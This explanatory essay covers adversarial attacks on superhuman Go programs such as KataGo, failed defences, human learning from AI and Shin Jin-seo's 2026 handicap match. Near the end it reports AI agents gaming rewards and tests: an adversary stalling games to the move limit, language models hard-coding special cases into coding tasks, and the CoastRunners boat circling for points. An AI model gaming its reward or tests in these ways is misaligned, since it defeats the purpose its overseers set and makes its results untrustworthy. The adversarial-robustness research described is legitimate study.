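The team also ran the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any further training. It won far fewer games than against KataGo, while people did much better:

| Program | The adversary | People |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 97.3% of 1,000 games (4,096 visits) | Pelrine won 14 of 15 against JBXKata005 and also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits |
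| Leela Zero | 8 wins in 132 games, or 6.1% (40,000 visits) | Pelrine won 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits and also won at 100,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 wins in 142 games, or 3.5% (80,000 visits) | Other players have beaten it |
| FineArt and Sai | Not tested | Other players have beaten them |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the programs used different amounts of search and people played far fewer games. But the difference has a good explanation. The adversary kept predicting that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would reply as KataGo would, and it could not correct itself when they replied differently, while Pelrine could adjust his plan during the game.

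Even a 3.5% win rate is high for such a weak player. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team calculated that someone who won that often against the world's top-ranked human would be among the world's 250 best players. The adversary beat both programs with the cyclic attack.

David Wu, who developed KataGo, gave test positions with rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all of them misjudged these positions as badly as KataGo did. The adversary's low win rates against the other programs therefore don't mean that they understood rings better. They may have been less likely to form a ring, but Wu thinks the main reason for the low win rates is that the adversary had trained only against KataGo.

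### Why the programs misjudge rings

Wu suspects the error comes from how the networks pass information across the board. KataGo and the other programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Information about a distant part of a group has to travel from stone to stone through many layers.

A network could use this process to count liberties by passing a running total along a chain. If the stones at one end have two liberties, the next stones have one, and the stones at the far end have three, the total goes from two to three to six. This works for any chain with ends. In a ring, the total can travel back to the start, where the network adds the same liberties again and gets twelve. A ring that is almost out of liberties could therefore appear to have plenty.

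A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and self-play provides little training signal for it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so the simpler method would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and span only a few points, so the network can learn them separately.

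Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. If he breaks the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement usually disappears. Moving the liberties from inside the ring to outside makes little difference. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had questioned his theory because KataGo can handle simpler positions with liberties inside a group. Wu's experiments answer this objection well, since they suggest that the misjudgement depends on the ring rather than on where the liberties are.

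They do not show that the network counts the same liberties twice. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from ordinary program code, so it should not need to rely entirely on its own counts. Wu has since recommended looking at eyes instead. If the network counted one eye twice while going around a ring of stones, it would judge that the group had two eyes and was therefore permanently safe.

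In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives a related example called the two-headed dragon. Players use a rule of thumb to tell a real eye from a false one, based on who controls the points at its corners. Some rings of stones have only false eyes by this rule but are still safe. People find this confusing at first too, but they usually understand it after a few examples. KataGo needs many more, and such shapes are rare in its training games.

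Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks tend to learn a simple method that fails on rings, and that their training includes too few rings to correct it. The shortage of rings is now better supported than the role of convolution. KataGo's judgement improved when Wu added ring positions to its training. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a later Go program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, was also vulnerable, so convolution cannot be the whole cause.

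Wang's team also looked inside KataGo's network. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that one contained a complete ring and the other a broken one. Both positions in a pair had the same best move, and every group was equally safe in both, but in some pairs KataGo evaluated the two positions drastically differently. The team then compared the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer calculates from a position.

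The clearest difference appeared in the 26th of about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Completing the ring changed two or three of the 26th layer's channels across the entire board, even though the positions were otherwise almost identical. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. When the team altered a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, these channels did not change the same way.

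The same channels also changed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions, so they are probably involved in the misjudgement. This comparison does not show what they calculate, and the team warns that the error may begin in an earlier layer and only become obvious in the 26th.

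## Why the Go weakness has been hard to remove

Wang's team used one hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing too early. KataGo's misjudgement of rings is harder to fix because the error is in the network's evaluation of the board, so removing it means training or building the network differently. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of doing this and beat all three.

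Go should have been a favourable case for defence. KataGo plays far better than people on average, its opponents can only make legal moves, and even a novice can learn to defend against the cyclic attack. For each defence, researchers froze the finished program and trained a new adversary against it, using the method from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The defences mostly stopped the original attack, but a newly trained adversary is a harder test.

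### Training on ring positions

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes his earlier use of a similar method, in which he trained KataGo for a week on a single Go problem that modern programs all got wrong.

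Training KataGo on ring positions worked well against the original adversary. A network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to FAR AI. But Wang's team trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network playing at 4,096 visits a move. Although KataGo had received about three times as much training on ring positions by December 2023, Tseng's team still produced a cyclic adversary that beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

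Wu added positions from that attack in February 2024, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. The team then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Its training started from an existing adversary and took 293 more GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). That is less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo, or 9% if the earlier adversary's training is included.

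People can use this attack too. Kellin Pelrine, who had learned the original cyclic attack by hand, used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 network, playing at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt.

### The gift attack

The team also looked for weaknesses that did not involve rings. They took a version of the original adversary from before it learned the cyclic attack and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned what they call the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits. The network is already superhuman at about 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

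The attack relies on the *superko* rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo places a stone beside one of its own, and the adversary immediately captures both with a single stone. KataGo needs to capture that stone in return, but the rule forbids it because the capture would restore the board to how it was before KataGo placed the second stone. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had been dead.

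FAR AI's article *Beyond the Board* (2024) calls KataGo's gift inexplicable. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. The gift would have gained nothing even without those rules. Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions, so the weakness had probably gone unnoticed for some time. After he added the positions to KataGo's training, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network.

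While learning to beat KataGo, the gift adversary also found a loophole in its training. The team had limited games to 900 moves and scored any unfinished game as it stood. The adversary began dragging games out to the limit, which could have let it win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. When the team counted these games as losses, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they penalized these games more heavily than ordinary losses.

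### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training covered only known attacks. For the second defence, Tseng's team tried to find new attacks and defend against them over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest ordinary self-play, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it generally still beat the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, location and the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person who knows how to defend, but what KataGo learned from one variation carried over poorly to the next.

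The team also trained two adversaries without using any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. One leaves many of its own stones in *atari*, meaning KataGo could capture them on its next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the hardened program. The other starts by passing several times and won 91%. Wu notes in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the atari attack is still a cyclic attack.

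The 5% figure makes the attack look less compute-intensive than it was, because the hardened program's total includes about 21,700 GPU-days for KataGo's original training. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, while training KataGo in the nine defensive rounds took only 282. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less computing than finding a new one. But the defender also has to find the attacks, and over the nine rounds this took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo against them.

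The hardened program also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits, although the hardened program was still clearly superhuman.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence tested Wu's suspicion that convolutional networks caused the weakness. The team replaced KataGo's network with a *vision transformer* and trained it from scratch through self-play. Each layer of a vision transformer can combine information from anywhere on the board instead of mainly from neighbouring points.

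The new program was around the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again using rings. Pelrine carried out the attack by hand to beat the program at the same setting, and found it the easiest of the new attacks to perform. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

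The transformer had only 16 layers, so a deeper one might do better. However, the team found the same error on an 11-by-11 board, where information has less distance to travel. At 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced the estimate to 1.7%. A commenter who had blamed convolution wrote "looks like I was wrong" in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*.

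The type of network may still affect how serious the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tests a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original cyclic adversary, the paper's measure of how often the attack works fell from 70% for a purely convolutional network to 24% for the mixed one. This improvement is against a fixed attack, which Wu's training also stopped. An adversary trained against the mixed network would be a harder test.

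### Where more search helped

More search lowered the success rate of every new attack, but by very different amounts:

| Program attacked | New adversary | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | Falls sharply above 1,024 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
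| Hardened KataGo | Ninth round | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Hardened KataGo | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Hardened KataGo | Early passes | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The gift attack fails against deeper search because KataGo's loss follows only a few moves after its mistake. The attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to reach the moves that follow. Pelrine could make it work when KataGo used a single visit, but all his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. In a cyclic attack, the capture can come much longer after the decisive mistake, so the search has to look further ahead.

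The gift, atari and early-pass adversaries won between 13% and 29% of games against programs using 512 visits even when they used no search themselves, so they were not winning simply because they searched more than their opponents.

The table also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. If the team had trained only the atari and early-pass adversaries, the hardened program would have looked fairly secure at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary did much better, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Progress in training an adversary is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

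### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play can leave an error in place when both copies of the program share it. Suppose a correct attack always captures a certain kind of ring, but each copy rates the ring as safe and captures it in only one game in a hundred. If the ring's owner wins the other 99, the average result is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and training moves the value estimate towards 0.98. That estimate is accurate for games between copies but badly wrong against an opponent who attacks every such ring correctly.

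The random noise in KataGo's self-play is unlikely to correct this, because capturing a ring takes many moves. If it took ten moves, each with a 5% chance of being played, self-play would produce all ten in only about one of every ten trillion attempts. KataGo's current training run has produced about 106 million games. The example overstates the difficulty, since search would find the last few moves once the capture was close, but a long plan is still much harder to discover by accident than a single good move.

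In theory, a self-play program that stored a separate value for every Go position and kept trying every move in each would eventually learn perfect play, but no computer could do this for a full-sized board. KataGo uses one network for all positions, so a rule that works for ordinary groups also affects how it judges rings. Its search would find the best move, but only with unlimited time. The guarantee for regret minimisation, the method behind the poker programs, applies to a strategy averaged over all of training, and KataGo does not train that way.

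Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause because the weakness survived the change of network. They also found that both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. This counts against David Silver's view that self-play corrects its own errors if it runs long enough, at least for the amounts of training tried so far.

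The transformer also misplayed the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening sequence that Wu had taught KataGo with extra training positions. Tseng's team did not have those positions, and the weakness caused their program's loss to a professional.

Self-play may not be the whole cause of the ring problem. Ju and colleagues trained both their networks on a million human games rather than self-play games, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings. Large rings are rare in games between people too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than where the games come from.

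### Does skilled play become more transitive?

KataGo can be much stronger than professionals and still lose to an adversary that novices beat, because strength in Go is not fully transitive. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap between strength and robustness in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to beat them. The result comes from only one training run per agent.

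Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that such rock-paper-scissors cycles become less important as players improve. They pictured a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles among players at that level. The top is wide in the middle, where many different styles beat one another, and narrows towards perfect play.

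This must hold at the very tip in Go, where play is perfect, because no opponent can exploit a perfect player. Results on small boards are consistent with this. Wu considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, and the new adversaries found no cyclic or gift attacks on boards that small. On the full board, KataGo is well above every human player but may still be far from perfect, so large non-transitive cycles are possible. The apparent shape also depends on which players are sampled. A sample of only professionals and ordinary Go programs would look almost perfectly transitive, but adding one adversary that uses the cyclic attack would create a non-transitive cycle that includes the strongest program.

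Training against a more varied group of opponents might remove some of these cycles, as DeepMind tried to do with AlphaStar's league. Tseng and colleagues recommend testing such methods in Go, but the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), opponents trained to exploit league-trained agents succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% against agents trained without a league. Another option is to let the program keep learning during an attack, so that the adversary could not practise indefinitely against a fixed target.

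### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become considerably stronger since Tseng's team tested it. Its developers published the first official release with transformer support in July 2026, and they describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. In late August they began switching the main training run to transformers. By mid-September they reported that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back.

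Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, or a case of a person beating one with a cyclic attack. The latest network that Tseng's team attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, because doing so would have required changing their software. KataGo's published updates for 2025 and 2026 contain no mention of ring positions.

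KataGo's own ratings do not show whether the weakness remains. They use a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but all of them are versions of KataGo and could share the weakness. The old attacks probably work less well now, given how quickly earlier networks learned to stop them. A new adversary would probably still find a way to win, since one did after every defence the team tried, but it might need much more computing power.

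### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

The best argument against calling KataGo superhuman is that it makes mistakes an ordinary amateur would avoid. Tseng and colleagues define a standard for this, which they call *human-robust*. In their hypothetical test, an observer who knows exactly when the program is about to go wrong would hand those decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if that person, without knowing what happens next, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. KataGo fails this test. In the main cyclic attacks, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, and against the gift attack, an amateur would not offer the gift.

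This objection is stronger than the fact that KataGo sometimes loses, because any imperfect program could lose to a much better player. Here the opponent plays badly, and KataGo misses a defence that beginners can understand. If "superhuman" means that a person could not improve on the program's decisions, KataGo is not superhuman.

KataGo's results in ordinary play support calling it superhuman. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts this advantage at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. He still lost the first game. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game he planned to protect his lead, partly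 by using the Flying Dagger to settle a large area early. Neither report describes a cyclic attack.

People who call KataGo superhuman can also argue that it faces a test no human champion has to pass. An adversary can play millions of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which never learns from its defeats. A human champion who forgot every game might also have a weakness that a bad player could exploit. The argument is plausible, but it does not explain why KataGo misses a defence that amateurs find without special preparation.

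The evidence supports calling KataGo superhuman in the sense that it is stronger than the best people in ordinary play, but not that its judgement is better than a person's in every position. Tseng and colleagues call the programs superhuman on average, but conclude that none of their defences made KataGo as robust as a human player.

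## What people learned from the programs

Professional players have studied these programs' games since 2016 and copied some of their strategies. A strategy is worth copying if it won because it was good play, rather than only because one opponent did not know how to answer it. Checking whether it still works once opponents know about it helps to tell the two apart.

### Strategies that survive being known

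The poker game with a single bet allows an exact test. Suppose the caller has never seen a bet of ten times the pot and folds to every one. A bettor who makes that bet with every hand always wins the pot. Once the caller learns this and calls every time, the bettor's average falls to half a pot, which is no better than never bluffing. A bettor who bluffs at the equilibrium rate averages 0.95 pots whether the caller always folds or always calls. Betting every hand therefore earns 0.05 pots more than the equilibrium rate while the caller folds, and 0.45 pots less once the caller starts calling.

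Several of the programs' strategies would probably fail against an opponent who knew them well enough to recognise them in a new form. Diplodocus's early fleets left Germany's western border open, and the plan worked because French players saw no threat. Cicero's excuse about a missed message became less effective when repeated to the same person. The cyclic attack fails against human beginners, but new versions kept beating KataGo, which had learned to handle particular rings but not the general idea.

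AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion passes the test. Professionals now play it in ordinary openings against opponents who have studied it just as thoroughly.

A strategy can also keep working after opponents know about it and still be of little use to people. For example, a person probably can't control massed Stalkers well enough to use them as AlphaStar did.

Testing whether a program's strategy is sound takes time, because people can know about a strategy long before they work out how to counter it. The professionals who played Libratus had daily logs of its hands and still lost the 20-day match. If its overbets still work after years of study by strong players, that will be much better evidence that they are sound than the match result.

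### Overbets after Libratus

According to Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus, overbets became common among strong players after the 2017 match. If he is right, their value probably doesn't depend on surprise alone, since the surprise would have worn off as they became common. Any advantage Libratus gained from its opponents' inexperience should shrink as players get used to facing huge bets.

But Brown's account is one participant's impression. Online poker sites record every hand, so a researcher could count how often strong players bet more than the pot before and after January 2017. It would also help to know whether those bets made money against experienced opponents.

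Even a sharp rise in overbetting would not prove that players had learned it from Libratus. Professionals also train with *solvers*, commercial programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies for particular situations, which were on sale before the match. A solver normally considers only the bet sizes that its user enters, so a player who thought overbets were foolish might never have entered them. Libratus may have prompted players to study overbets, which they then learned to use from solvers.

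### Better moves, or better memories?

Go has a much better record of what changed, because archives hold professional games from long before the programs existed. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move, and rated a decision as better when the difference was smaller. This required 58 billion simulated positions, about 10,000 for each move. They also recorded which moves were novel, meaning nobody had played them in earlier games.

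Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

Players could have achieved much of this by memorising openings. Suppose that a professional's first 60 moves used to lower their chance of winning by an average of two percentage points each, and now lower it by 1.5. The player could have done this without improving in general, by memorising 20 moves that now lose only half a point each and playing the other 40 exactly as before. Memorised moves can count as novel too, because the first professional to copy a program's new move is playing something that no person had played.

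If professionals study with one Go program and researchers grade them with a similar one, players get credit for agreeing with the program even where it is wrong. This is a minor problem in ordinary openings, which programs judge very well.

Memorised openings count as knowledge if they work against opponents who have memorised them too, as the 3-3 invasion does. But memorising them does not show that professionals now judge unfamiliar positions better. To test that, researchers would have to look at moves played after a game has left the sequences that players study.

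### More complicated middlegames

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues follow games well beyond the opening. They measure how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another, which they call *strategic tension*.

They first divide a position into groups of stones and contested areas. KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point, and the researchers then add a stone at a random empty point and see how the predictions change. After many such trials, they give each pair $i$ and $j$ a link of strength

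$$s_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d/L}}{19}\;\sqrt{E_i E_j}\;\bigl|\operatorname{mean}(\Delta_i \Delta_j)\bigr|$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the predicted ownership around $i$, and the mean is over the trials. The link is strong if the same added stones tend to affect both $i$ and $j$. The exponential weakens links between distant parts of the board. In it, $d$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$, and $L$ is a length that shrinks as the board fills. The $E$ terms give more weight to groups with few liberties when two groups interact, and to large areas when a group borders one. The 19 is the width of the board.

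The tension of the whole position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many parts of the board affect one another at once. For example, if four groups are fighting in two separate pairs, with a link of strength 1 in each pair, the tension is 1. If all four affect one another with strength 1, it is 3.

Cerioli and his co-authors applied this to about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026. They chose major tournaments with long time limits, so that rushed moves would not distort the results, and added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. The total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise faster after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. A linear trend explains 64% of the variation between periods (p = 0.002).

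This rise is some evidence against the idea that professionals only memorised openings. Tension peaks in the middlegame, and few memorised sequences last that long, yet professionals' games since 2016 have had consistently higher tension than those of 2000–2015. However, a memorised opening can lead to a complicated middlegame, so memorisation could still account for part of the rise.

Tension falls as players get stronger, so general improvement can't explain why it rose among professionals. Beginners have the most, since they fight in close contact all over the board and leave many weak groups. Players ranked around 10 kyu, a middling amateur level, have about as much as a program that plays at random. The rise has brought professionals closer to Leela Zero, whose tension is slightly higher than theirs in the middlegame.

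The timing only partly fits the idea that professionals learned from AI. The trend peaked when they began to study with superhuman programs, but it started about eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start with Crazy Stone, an early program that used tree search. Crazy Stone was far weaker than any professional, so it is hard to see what it could have taught them. Something else probably started the trend, and AI may then have strengthened it. The study has no comparison group of professionals who avoided AI, so it can't measure the size of AI's effect.

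The study's title also overstates its results. Tension measures how complicated a position is and has little to do with who is winning. In balanced positions, professionals still make more errors as the middlegame goes on, while the tournament programs in the comparison seem to keep their error rates low. Professionals now enter more complicated positions, but their rising error rate suggests they don't yet handle them as well as programs do.

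Cerioli's team notes other research which found that players converge on fewer patterns after exposure to AI, and that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. These findings are compatible with an increase in novelty. If a hundred professionals drop their different favourite openings for the same new one, it is a novelty when the first of them plays it, but once they have all adopted it, it is a convention and the variety is gone. Players who learn from the same program may therefore discover more at first but play more alike later.

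### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played his three games against KataGo in a Seoul television studio. His nickname in the Korean press combines his surname with the Korean word for artificial intelligence. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the games, describes the match as an attempt to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help.

Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself. In *go lives*, Lantz compares it to one extra move at the start and calls it a slight advantage. The estimate that it gave Shin a 99% chance of winning assumes very strong play by both sides. Shin would lose points to KataGo throughout the game, so the result depended on whether he lost his entire 18.5-point head start.

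He also had far more time. He had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a type first sold in 2020. Shin received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, with a car for winning at least two, so he had good reason to try hard.

KataGo won the first game on 17 July. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that Shin resigned after 245 moves. Unexpected moves in the opening had unsettled him. He had hoped to win all three games, but 羊城晚报 reports that after this defeat he thought even one win would be difficult.

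For the second game, on 19 July, Shin chose the Flying Dagger. According to the Chinese report, he wanted to leave KataGo less room to catch up, though the choice might look like an attempt to exploit an old weakness because KataGo had needed extra training on this opening.

Shin's plan worked until the middlegame. 이 (2026), in *'신공지능' 신진서, AI 카타고에 반격…최종 3국서 승부 가린다*, a report in the newspaper Ilgan Sports, says that Shin stayed ahead for more than 150 moves and then cut KataGo's stones apart on move 160. The cut increased his lead but complicated the position, and KataGo counterattacked in the centre. Shin said afterwards that he had thought he would lose, but he calmed himself, found the right move and won by 4.5 points after almost five hours. It was the first official win by a professional against KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

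Shin avoided such fights almost entirely in the third game, on 21 July. KataGo changed its opening and began on a 3-4 point, one line closer to the edge than the corner's star point. Shin answered with a 3-4 point of his own, then built a strong position along the top and in the centre. *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026) reports that Shin's estimated chance of winning never fell below 99%. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

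Shin lost less of his head start when he played more simply. He gave up about 14 points of it in the second game, or 0.1 points for each move he made, and seven points in the third, or about 0.06 per move. Two games are too few to prove that avoiding fights caused the difference, but a smaller loss is what one would expect if KataGo's advantage is greatest in complicated positions.

이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports that Shin attributes his wins over KataGo to playing his own style instead of imitating AI. He told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that players should try to understand AI instead of copying it. A move that KataGo would choose may be wrong for Shin, because its value can depend on following it up as accurately as KataGo would. A person who is already ahead can do better with a slightly weaker move that keeps the game simple. Shin's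 style resembled AlphaGo's in this respect, since AlphaGo also gave up points for safety when it was winning.

Human opponents also have a psychological reason to avoid fights with a program. When KataGo attacks or leaves a weak group undefended, a person tends to assume it has worked out the consequences. 羊城晚报 argues that this assumption affects the player's confidence and choice of strategy.

KataGo may have made Shin's task easier by setting few traps, although it did counterattack in the second game. A human professional who gives a handicap often plays risky moves in the hope that a weaker opponent will answer them wrongly. Suppose a trap loses three points if Shin answers it correctly and gains 20 if he doesn't, and he would get it wrong a fifth of the time. On average the trap gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6 points. If the search models Shin as replying the way KataGo would, it values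 the trap at −3 and rejects it. KataGo has an optional setting for handicap games that models the opponent as searching less, which should make such risks more attractive. It is unclear from the match reports whether the organisers used it.

Shin almost certainly did not use a cyclic attack. In a successful one, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays high until shortly before it loses a huge ring of stones. Shin was far ahead throughout the third game, which had no large fight. He led for most of the second game but won by only 4.5 points, and capturing a large ring usually gives a much bigger margin. No account of either game describes a cyclic attack.

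Three games are too few to estimate precisely how often Shin would win on these terms. If his chance in each game were only 20%, he would still win at least two out of three about 10% of the time. The result is statistically compatible with any chance from about 9% to 99%. The wins do show that a person can beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap without relying on its known weakness, which professionals had not done before in official games.

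Shin's results are weaker evidence that people have caught up because of AI. He might have been strong enough to win on these terms without ever studying with a program, and his time advantage may have mattered as much as anything he had learned. A better comparison would be to give several professionals the same handicap and time limits and check whether those who had trained most with AI did better.

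Shin still considers games without a handicap too difficult, and he doesn't regard the result as a victory over AI. He says he mainly gained confidence that he could narrow the gap, and he would like to play again on terms less favourable to him.

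## Where designed competition ends

KataGo tried to beat Shin Jin-seo because its developers had trained it to win. Much the same is true of the other agents that have faced leading players, and it supports a simple argument about where their competitiveness came from:

1. Designers rewarded the agents for winning.
2. Winning against a person requires acting against that person's interests in the game.
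3. The designers therefore chose the competition with people, even where they did not foresee the strategy.

If this is right, a program that bluffs or captures a group of stones is pursuing the goal its designers gave it in a way they had not planned, and the move is no sign that the program has turned against people.

### Does the argument hold?

The claim about rewards fits AlphaGo better than it fits OpenAI Five, which also earned rewards for collecting resources, or Cicero, whose language model learned by imitating people. Most of the agents trained against programs, so strictly speaking, the designers rewarded the agents for beating copies of themselves. But the designers did choose the human opponents when they arranged the matches.

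The claim about a person's interests is harder to assess because players have more than one interest. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, lists three things a long-distance runner might be trying to do: take part in a race, win it, or cross the finish line before the others. A runner who cuts across the infield could cross the line first without winning.

AlphaGo acted against Lee Sedol's interest in winning, but he still got the match he had agreed to play. A runner who cuts across the infield, by contrast, deprives the others of a proper race as well as the win. Winning requires only acting against the opponent's interest in winning, so the argument covers only strategies that leave the opponent with a real game.

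It is also less convincing for games with more than two players. A Diplomacy player often does better by helping an ally for several years of the game, so rewarding an agent for its score does not determine whom it should betray or when.

A critic can object that choosing a goal is not the same as choosing the means. Suits points out that shooting a boxer is an extremely effective way to keep him down for a count of ten. A promoter who offers a prize for a knockout has not chosen shooting. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also provides experimental evidence that the same goal can lead to very different means. In that study, 44 versions of language models each made 60 attempts at the same kind of coding task. They cheated in 64% of attempts overall, nearly always by writing a special case into the code, but the rate was 100% for GPT-5 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

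The objection is weaker in Go, where the software accepts only legal moves. DeepMind gave AlphaGo those moves and a reward for winning, and so accepted in advance any legal way of winning, including move 37. The objection is much stronger when an agent can also reach its goal by means the designers never considered and would have rejected.

### Four tests of a strategy

Four questions help to show whether a strategy belongs to the competition that the designers set up:

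- **Reward:** Did the agent's training favour the strategy?
- **Rules:** Do the rules of the game permit it?
- **Soundness:** Would it hold up against a perfect opponent? Nothing beats a perfect opponent from an even position, so a sound strategy is one that loses nothing against such an opponent. An unsound one works only if the opponent has a weakness.
- **Boundary:** Does it stay inside the game, affecting the opponent only through the moves, bets or messages that the game provides?

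| Strategy | Reward | Rules | Soundness | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Inside |
| Libratus's overbets | Yes | Yes | Probably, with the right share of bluffs | Inside |
| Cicero's excuse | Unclear | Yes | No | Borderline |
| AlphaStar's fast control | Yes | Yes, until the 2019 limits | Yes, but much of the advantage came from human slowness | Inside |
| Cyclic attack | Yes, for the adversary | Yes | No | Inside |

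Move 37 and the overbets do well on all four tests. Only their soundness is in doubt, because nobody knows what perfect play is in Go or full no-limit poker.

The cyclic attack fails only the soundness test, since even a beginner can learn to stop it. It still counts as designed, because Wang's team trained the adversary specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses. A strategy that depends on an opponent's weakness can therefore be what its designers wanted.

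Pulling a damaged unit out of a fight, as AlphaStar does, is sound play against any opponent, but much of AlphaStar's advantage came from speed. Sound play therefore doesn't show that an agent won through the skill its designers wanted to test.

Cicero's excuse for missing a message is the hardest case. Diplomacy players expect broken promises, but the excuse relies on the courtesy people ordinarily show someone who has been busy. Of the five strategies, it comes closest to adversarial behaviour that nobody designed, because Meta wanted honest messages and the excuse probably came from imitation rather than the reward.

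A strategy can pass the reward test and still not be what the designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues recount how OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward and assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

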